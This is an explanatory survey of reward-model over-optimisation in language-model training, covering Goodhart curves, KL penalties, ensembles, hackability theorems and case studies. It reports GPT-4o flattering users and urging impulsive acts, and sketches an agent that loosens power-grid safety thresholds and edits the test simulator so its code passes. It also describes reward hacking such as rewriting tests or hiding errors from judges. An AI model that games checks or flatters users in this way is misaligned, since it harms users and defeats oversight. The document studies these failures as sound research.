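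Using the formula requires an estimate of $c$, but a sample of 1,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of containing an invented source, and the correlation looks perfect in a sample without one. In their chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues got a slightly higher gold reward by penalising $\chi^2$ instead of KL divergence (16.94 against 16.81, starting from 16.37), but the difference was within the variation between runs. For agents that act over many steps, the guarantee applies to the situations they reach as well as their actions, because many small changes in an insulin dose can add up to a dangerous blood sugar level.

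Another guarantee depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls errors *heavy-tailed* if the probability of large values falls more slowly than exponentially. Raising a one-in-a-million response to 1% of the policy's output adds less than 0.1 nats of KL divergence. If the reward model overrates that response by 1,000 points, the average proxy reward rises by 10. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy's proxy reward can grow without limit while its KL divergence approaches zero and its gold reward does not improve.

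If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty enough can raise the gold reward to any level. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of responses sampled from a chatbot were light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. The errors in the example depend on quality, because only a poor answer gets the extra 10 points.

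### Checks before a full training run

New human comparisons of the policy's own responses show whether the reward model can rank the kind of responses it will score in training. With 400 comparisons, a measured accuracy of 66% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Scoring several responses to each prompt also identifies, without further human judgements, the prompts on which the scores hardly differ. The comparisons will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs one time in 10,000, and they cover only the starting policy. They also miss faults that the judges don't notice.

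To find rare faults, a team can sample 50,000 responses, score them all, and have people read only those with the highest scores, since scoring takes much less work than human reading. In the example, about five responses with invented sources would be at the top of the list. A more aggressive search changes a text token by token to raise its score. When Kwa and colleagues did this to a seven-billion-parameter reward model, they found texts so improbable that a policy writing one of them 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by about 13 nats for a negligible gain in reward. That is mildly reassuring, but a search that ends in gibberish may have missed fluent, persuasive text that training would reach in small steps.

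A small trial run tests the reward model, the policy and the training algorithm together. The team trains the policy briefly, then has people, or a stronger judge not used in training, compare its new responses with its old ones. The comparison can expose problems that no fixed set of responses contains. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports from its training curves that a policy raised its score from a seven-billion-parameter reward model by writing longer answers, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. However, a short trial favours reward models with widely spread scores and may end before the gold reward starts to fall.

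## How far to optimise against an imperfect score

The proxy reward usually keeps rising whether or not the policy is still improving, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop training. They need other ways to find out how far they can optimise against a reward model before the policy stops improving.

### Why the highest score selects for errors

Suppose that each response's proxy reward is its gold reward plus an unrelated error, and that both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If we draw 100 responses and keep the one with the highest proxy reward, that reward is about 3.5 above average, but the response's gold reward is only about 1.8 above average. A response that comes top out of 100 is usually good, but the reward model has usually overrated it as well. The share of the gain that is real equals

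$$\frac{\text{variance of the gold reward}}{\text{variance of the gold reward}+\text{variance of the error}}$$

which here is one half.

Errors like these make the score too optimistic, but optimisation still helps, because the gold reward rises by half as much as the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, attribute falls in the gold reward mainly to responses unlike those in the comparisons, to which the reward model applies a rule, such as "longer is better", that no longer holds. Both effects are forms of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that training moves towards surface features such as length because a policy can often produce them more easily than better answers.

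### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues would have needed far too many human judgements to plot the gold reward precisely, so they used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. In each pair of responses, they labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labelled pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, either by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty.

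The gold reward rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

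For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows from N alone. Let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that a given response outscores. Picking the best of N multiplies the response's probability by $Nu^{N-1}$, and the average of $\ln u$ among the winners is $-1/N$. The average logarithm of the multiplier is therefore

$$\text{KL}=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that this is strictly an upper bound. For example, a model that always gives the same answer has a KL divergence of zero whatever N is.

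With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, numbers chosen for illustration, the best-of-N formula gives:

| Responses drawn (N) | KL divergence in nats | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | **1.25** |
| 60,000 | 10 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

Sixteen draws achieve about 80% of the highest possible gain, and reaching the peak takes almost 90 times as many. In this example, the computation required would stop most users of best-of-N long before over-optimisation did.

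Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the second formula peaks at 7.4 nats with a gain of 1.36 and returns to zero at 55 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to achieve the same improvement and before the gold reward fell. A KL budget that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

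The coefficients are easiest to interpret if scores follow bell curves. The inequality that Aouad and colleagues used for their ceiling then limits the rise in the average proxy reward to $\sqrt2\,d$ standard deviations. The gold reward rises by the proxy's rise times the correlation between the two. When errors vary as much as quality, the correlation is 0.71, so at that limit the gold reward rises by $d$, which corresponds to $\alpha=1$. The $\beta$ term measures the further loss of gold reward from responses on which the reward model's rules fail.

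Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they allowed more optimisation and a higher peak. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons clearly helped, but training four times on the same ones made no difference.

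Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about today's much larger models. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves may not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which theirs could not do.

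The design also leaves out the judges' own mistakes, because the gold reward model's choices were correct by definition.

### The same curve without a reward model

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the falling gold reward with models from a different family. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same pattern even in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, with seven KL budgets each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

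The win rate rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. With large budgets, the models often did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was more robust. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-N formula, so these data are not enough to distinguish between them.

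DPO can over-optimise because its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses in a comparison change relative to each other. Doubling the preferred response's probability reduces the loss exactly as much as halving it while quartering the other's, but in the second case the probability that both lose goes to responses that appear in no comparison. Rafailov and colleagues found that preferred responses became less likely during training. Some of this decline accompanied improvement, but beyond a certain point the win rate fell.

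Length explains only part of the decline. Correcting for length changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate, but over-optimisation remained and may have got worse. A DPO-trained model's accuracy at separating preferred from rejected responses was also almost useless for predicting its win rate.

### When a KL penalty protects

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, but at any given divergence it raised the proxy reward without raising the gold reward. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

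Whether a limit on KL divergence is enough depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a policy needs a KL divergence of at least 50 nats from the original policy to raise its average error by 10. With the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues analysed, it can do so within any KL limit, however small. Suppose that the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so errors above one million occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that produces them five times in a million raises its average error by 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.00007 nats. It could achieve the same increase with even less divergence by producing larger errors more rarely.

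Kwa and colleagues showed that selecting responses with very high scores causes the same problem, even when KL divergence isn't used, if the errors are heavy-tailed enough.

Capping the score removes this danger, because a bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail. But a cap can introduce another error when extreme results matter. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

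A KL limit is much more useful when errors are light-tailed, because a policy within the limit can raise its average error only by a limited amount. Improvement still isn't guaranteed, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. In their example, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but on responses within 1 of the average it makes errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the reward model seems unbiased.

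Responses that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 3 have an average quality of only 0.34. Very good responses are so rare that a score above 3 almost always belongs to an ordinary response with a large error. Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 therefore lowers average quality, even though every error is light-tailed. With normal distributions, this could not happen if errors were independent of quality.

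Kwa and colleagues tested open reward models, which seemed to have light tails. They therefore suspect that dependent errors of this kind explain why gold rewards fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They also conclude that the KL penalty cannot be the only reason RLHF has worked so far.

### Finding the point to stop

Early stopping requires a measure of quality that the policy is not trained to maximise. People can compare responses from successive versions of the policy, but that is slow, so developers often use another reward model or a language model as the judge.

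A second reward model used to check the first must be different enough not to share its mistakes. In a 2022 test discussed by Eisenstein and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers fitted two reward models to separate parts of their comparison data, trained the policy on one and monitored its score on the other. The two scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. But both reward models came from networks pretrained on the same text, so they probably shared some mistakes, and the gap between their scores may have understated the over-optimisation.

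Eisenstein and colleagues monitored training with two evaluators: a larger reward model fitted to the same preference data as the reward model used for training, and a general language model not trained on that data. The language model detected more cases in which further training made responses worse.

Stopping at the right time avoids the decline but does not raise the peak, which requires a better reward signal. A strong KL penalty has the same limitation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), a penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation on its own also greatly reduced gold reward.

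### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same response. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, each with a different random starting point for its final layer and a different order of the data. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. With invented scores, and a penalty of half the variance, the three methods work like this:

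| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Poor answer that one model overrates | 4.0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | **1.2** | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Poor answer that all five overrate | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | **3.0** | **2.9** | **3.0** |

The cautious methods reject the second response and the mean does not. None of the three rejects the last one.

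Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, but also ran a version with a quarter of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement between people. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The cautious ways of combining the ensemble's scores showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy.

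In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it. Combining them with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it with almost no loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 20 times as large. The benefit added to the gains from larger reward models or more data.

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results than these when they used comparisons made by people. They also tested how different the reward models in an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five networks from scratch and trained five copies of each on the comparisons, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but they disagreed much more about a trained policy's responses, especially if their pretraining differed.

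On summarisation, picking the best of 64 responses with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining won 87.3% of the time, and one whose members had separate pretraining won 90%. Separate pretraining also made declines during reinforcement learning rarer, but it is expensive.

Even in the best ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. One policy trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the comparisons were lists. All the reward models had learned to score the same features highly and still did this on answers far outside the range of their data, so their agreement made the wrong scores look reliable.

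Averaging reward models reduces only the error they don't share. If half the variance of each model's error is common to all of them, averaging five models cuts the variance by 40%, and averaging infinitely many cuts it by 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise proves that as an ensemble grows, training approaches the best policy for the average reward, which includes any bias the members share.

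Ensembles whose members share parts of one network need less computing, but the members may make more of the same errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* uses one network with three output layers instead of three separate networks, and the gold reward was about the same. However, the three outputs all depend on one internal representation, so they all miss whatever it fails to capture. The 100 small networks in the information-directed algorithm have the same limitation.

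### Fresh comparisons and other penalties

New comparisons can correct errors that every reward model in an ensemble shares, provided that the judges notice them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. Suppose that a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

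$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac dk\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)+\beta d\ln k$$

The last term is the benefit of collecting new comparisons. In the example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, using four stages instead of one would raise the gain at the original peak from 1.36 to 3.24.

That figure is almost certainly too high. The formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it overstates the gains from very short stages and implies that an unlimited number of stages would bring unlimited improvement. Gao and colleagues say the formula probably fails near zero, and they had not tested it over several rounds. The direction of the effect is more credible, since other experiments have shown that on-policy comparisons help. The benefit appears only in the $\beta$ term, so new comparisons would not reduce the ordinary overestimation that comes from selecting on a noisy score.

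Other defences change the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues replaced KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which gave them a guarantee but hardly any measurable improvement in their chatbot. IPO, a method related to DPO, did better. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between two responses grows, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap and rises beyond it. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, IPO moved the model less far from its starting point than DPO did at the same setting, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. These results are a reason to try IPO, but they come from one summarisation task judged by GPT-4 and are not enough to rely on.

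### Why no useful proxy is safe for every policy

All these defences reduce the damage from a flawed proxy. A more ambitious goal is to find an imperfect proxy that does no harm, perhaps because it leaves out only unimportant details. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if changing the policy to raise the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward.

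This is possible for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1 each, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic, worth 1, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.

It becomes much harder when a policy can choose at random, as language models do. Take three responses with these rewards:

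| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the responses correctly, but optimising it can still lower the true reward. A policy that picks A or C with equal probability averages 0.5 on both rewards. Switching to a policy that always gives B raises the proxy reward to 0.6 but lowers the true reward to 0.4.

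Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy can be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards has the same average for all policies. For a single response, the average reward is a weighted sum of the response probabilities, so each reward function has a direction in which shifting the probabilities raises its average fastest. Unless the two directions are identical, some shift raises the proxy average and lowers the true one, and any policy that gives every response some probability can make a small shift of that kind.

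Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help. Some useful unhackable pair of rewards always exists if we consider only a finite list of policies, but a neural network can represent too many policies for developers to list and check.

The theorem is less alarming than it first sounds, because it concerns only whether some harmful change exists, and training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the proxy's best policy does worse than the starting policy on the true reward. The proxy in the table is not hackable by this definition, since its best policy always gives A. The paper proves that the rewards its repair method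 produces are not hackable by this definition either.

Developers can therefore hope for a proxy that is safe from a particular starting policy with a particular amount of optimisation, but not for one that is safe however it is optimised. Skalse and colleagues suggest treating a learned reward as an aid to training rather than as a full statement of what people want.

### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

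In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask what happens when an agent is capable enough to find the best policy for its proxy in the real world. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The designers fix the proxy before the agent learns how its environment works.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could do little harm, since it would struggle to get any code changes accepted.

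Designers can fix each such loophole once they know about it. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to list in advance, and they calculate how much information about people's preferences a safe proxy must contain:

$$I\ \ge\ \frac1p\,D(v\,\|\,v_0)$$

Here $I$ is the information in bits, $p$ is the agent's highest chance of bringing about any one specified outcome if it tried, and $v$ is the average true reward below which the result counts as catastrophic. The number $v_0$ is slightly above the average true reward from pursuing a random objective, and $D(v\,\|\,v_0)$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $v$ and $v_0$.

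A simple case shows why the bound takes this form. Suppose each outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), so $v_0$ is the share of outcomes that are safe. Divide the outcomes at random into a billion groups, only one of which will be possible. The designers don't know which one, so the proxy has to favour a safe outcome in many of the groups. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and $v=0.5$, that takes about 4 bits per group, or about 4 billion bits in total.

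A comparison provides at most one bit, so 4 billion bits is over 150 times what the 26 million comparisons behind Skywork-Reward-V2 could provide. But it is only 500 megabytes, and it can come from any source, including pretraining, which supplies much of a reward model's information. It is unclear whether the pretraining text covers the strange outcomes that a very capable agent could produce, but the bound alone does not rule out a safe proxy.

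Marklund and colleagues reach far larger totals by supposing that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy needs millions or billions of outcomes. That estimate is questionable because the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a complete description of one would be. If only one outcome in a trillion were safe, the example would need about 19 bits per group instead of 4. Safe outcomes would have to be vastly rarer than that to require terabytes each.

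The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Real reward models generalise, so Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which all outcomes within a known category have the same value. They argue that there would still be a huge number of categories, assuming that the outcomes in each category are either all possible or all impossible. Broad categories would violate that assumption. For example, an agent could nearly always find some way to keep the lights on safely, so $p$ for that category would be close to 1 and the multiplier would almost disappear. In their defence, such a broad category would also contain bad outcomes, and separating these from the good ones takes more information.

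Limiting the agent's capability is another way to stay safe. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information about people's preferences can make an agent better than a harmless, ignorant one, if it is kept close enough to the ignorant one. They call this *Goldilocks' Law*, and it matches the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve. But the proof shows only that a suitable proxy and limit exist. It does not identify them or guarantee a large gain. Developers today similarly keep a policy close to a pretrained model, but that model already knows a great deal about the world, so staying close to it does not guarantee harmlessness.

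The strongest reply to the argument is that designers need not fix the objective in advance. In the simple case, a proxy has to cover a billion groups only because nobody knows yet which one is possible. If designers wait until the agent has found out, they only have to describe safe outcomes in that group, which takes about 4 bits instead of 4 billion. Marklund and colleagues themselves propose that agents keep learning preferences while they work and ask about outcomes they are unsure of, but they leave open when this would avert catastrophe. The agent would at least have to ask before doing anything irreversible, and the people answering would have to understand its proposal. On the power grid, they would need to know that the agent planned to loosen the safety thresholds, not just that it expected fewer outages.

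## Finding and fixing behaviour that the reward encouraged by mistake

Limits on optimisation reduce the damage from a flawed reward, but developers still have to examine the model's outputs to find which habits the reward has encouraged. At OpenAI, users and staff noticed two such habits once the models were in use. Sword Health, a health company, used a language model to look for such habits during training.

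### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weights given to these signals determine which one prevails when they conflict. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

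As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison 0.25 points towards flattery. With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 0.35, and with any two, by 0.1. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.15, so training makes it more common.

OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, but none of the tests that could block a release measured flattery, even though the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. But that test counted thumbs-up clicks among its measures, so it partly relied on the same signal as the reward that had caused the problem. The only warning came from expert testers, who chat with each new model before its release. Some of them said that its behaviour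 "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and decided that behaviour problems could block a launch even when A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

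OpenAI published this explanation a week after the release and called it an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model with one change removed at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

### Goblins in GPT-5

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause.

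Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming. A few months later, GPT-5.4 produced a bigger increase, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

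Most of ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" were in responses to users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Those responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions. Their rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of ChatGPT's other responses.

The instructions alone might have explained this, so OpenAI also checked the rewards. It compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned these creatures. Comparing outputs within a task is important because a playful task might otherwise produce both more mentions of goblins and higher scores.

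OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. If the rate with them doubled from 4% to 8%, for example, the rate without them might double from 0.05% to 0.1%. The same network produces both kinds of response, so reinforcing a phrase in one setting can make it more likely in others.

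The habit then spread through reused data. Developers often use a model's outputs as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

This is why removing the reward was not enough. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions, which doesn't remove the model's underlying tendency to make them.

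There is strong evidence that the reward favoured creature words, but weaker evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training, because something else could have raised both rates together. Training a model without that reward would show whether it did, but OpenAI does not describe such a run.

An audit like this also needs a suspect. OpenAI could compare outputs with and without "goblin" only because somebody had already noticed the word.

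### Penalties written during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for behaviour that the reward might have encouraged by mistake. The two tasks were replying to a patient as a counsellor and writing a short story. The counselling reward model was learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model from readers' preferences. The policy was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which they trained for 200 steps.

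They checked progress on separate benchmarks, where another language model rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6 and stories from 0 to 100. When they trained on the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell, which is the usual pattern of over-optimisation.

The policy had instead learned habits that were visible in its outputs. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also appeared in the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, even though the reward model never scored that reasoning. The share of reasoning that named the Reddit forum the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

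Opening a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when the policy does it repeatedly, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect repetition across replies. To give the reward model the policy's earlier turns, Baldo and colleagues also trained the policy on conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient, but the benchmark score still rose and fell.

Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties to the reward as training goes on:

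1. Every five steps, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 recent responses. It also sees their scores, which of them training is reinforcing, and the penalties already in force.
2. If it finds a flaw that the reward model seems to favour, it writes a penalty for it. The flaw has to appear in responses to at least two prompts, and a second check rejects duplicates.
3. A smaller language model checks every new response against all the current penalties.
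4. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled responses triggers it any more.

The reward at step $t$ is then

$$r_t(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_t}h_j(x,y)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the set of penalties in force, $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows behaviour $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 0.5 means that 62% of judges prefer the higher-scoring response. One penalty therefore outweighs a mild preference, and four together outweigh a preference shared by up to 88% of judges.

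A penalty works best if it is added early, while some responses still lack the habit. Training compares each response only with the fifteen others to the same prompt. If eight of the sixteen open with "Okay", the 0.5 penalty lowers their advantage by 0.25 and raises that of the other eight by 0.25. If all sixteen do, their rewards all fall by 0.5, so their advantages stay the same and the penalty does nothing to discourage the habit.

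Over the 200 steps, GLM 5.2 wrote 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. The counselling penalties covered asking several questions at once, offering the patient a menu of options and explaining at length why a technique works. The story penalties covered sentimental epilogues and plots that escalate to a cosmic scale. Opening with "Okay" became as common as before until a penalty explicitly covered it.

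In one example, a patient said that irritation "kinda took over". The policy trained on the reward model alone replied with a long recap and a bulleted list of exercises, while the policy trained with penalties asked what that looked like in the moment.

| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Average benchmark score late in training | Average reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
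| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The penalties improved the counselling score more than early stopping could have. Ordinary training peaked at 3.69, below the 3.84 reached late in training with penalties. The biggest gain was in whether replies sounded natural and free of set phrases, where the penalties raised the late-training score from 2.52 to 3.66.

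GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients in the benchmark and judged the results, so it may have favoured replies simply because they lacked the flaws it had named. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same counselling conversations, and both also scored the policy trained with penalties higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points compared with GLM's 0.45. This removes most of the concern for counselling, but the researchers did not report a similar check for stories. The ratings also come from language models rather than psychologists or patients.

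The penalties also replace some of the psychologists' judgement with GLM 5.2's. Counsellors often repeat a patient's words back to them, and two of the 20 penalties apply when a response does this at too much length. GLM 5.2 had instructions not to penalise genuine quality, but it had to judge what counted as genuine quality, so it may sometimes penalise what the psychologists had rightly preferred.

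### Why retraining the reward model did not suffice

A list of exploited habits, with examples, seems like the right data for repairing the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They paired responses to the same prompt so that the preferred response triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original set of about 30,000 comparisons and retrained the reward model.

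As before, the benchmark score of a policy trained on the new reward model rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the unwanted behaviours that GLM 5.2 found this time were new. The two reward models got 78.5% and 78.6% of held-out comparisons right, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted any difference between them. Adding evolving penalties to the new reward model improved the results again.

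The extra pairs cover habits that the first policy had developed but contain little about other habits, and training moved the second policy towards those. Penalties written during training can address new habits as they appear. They also use fewer resources, because developers don't have to retrain the reward model and start again, though a model still has to check every response.

The experiment is limited evidence against retraining in general. No psychologist judged the new pairs. Every winner had to score highly under the old reward model, so many winners probably had faults that the old model overrated and GLM 5.2 had missed. Training on them would teach the new model the same errors. The researchers also retrained only once. The result shows that correcting a reward model with a list of known faults isn't enough, but several rounds of new human comparisons might do better.

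Dynalize can penalise only what appears in the text. If a policy behaves well because it predicts that good behaviour will score highly, its outputs contain nothing to penalise.

### Whether models pursue the score itself

A model can start its replies with "Okay" without any information about how developers score them. Wang and colleagues classify such habits as exploits of surface features. They distinguish these from exploits of the evaluator, such as concealing errors from a judge, and exploits of the environment, such as rewriting the tests. Evaluator and environment exploits are easier for a model that has learned how training and testing work.

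Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research studied whether models act on such information in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the *grader*, the process that scores its outputs. A model can engage in reward hacking without being reward-seeking, as when a coding model always skips difficult tests out of habit. A reward-seeking model may also never cheat, if honest work earns the highest score.

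A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues tell them apart by changing what the model has learned about the grader. They fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with both preferences reversed.

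For example, Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension, and neither is wrong. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader favours comprehensions})-R(\text{grader favours loops})$$

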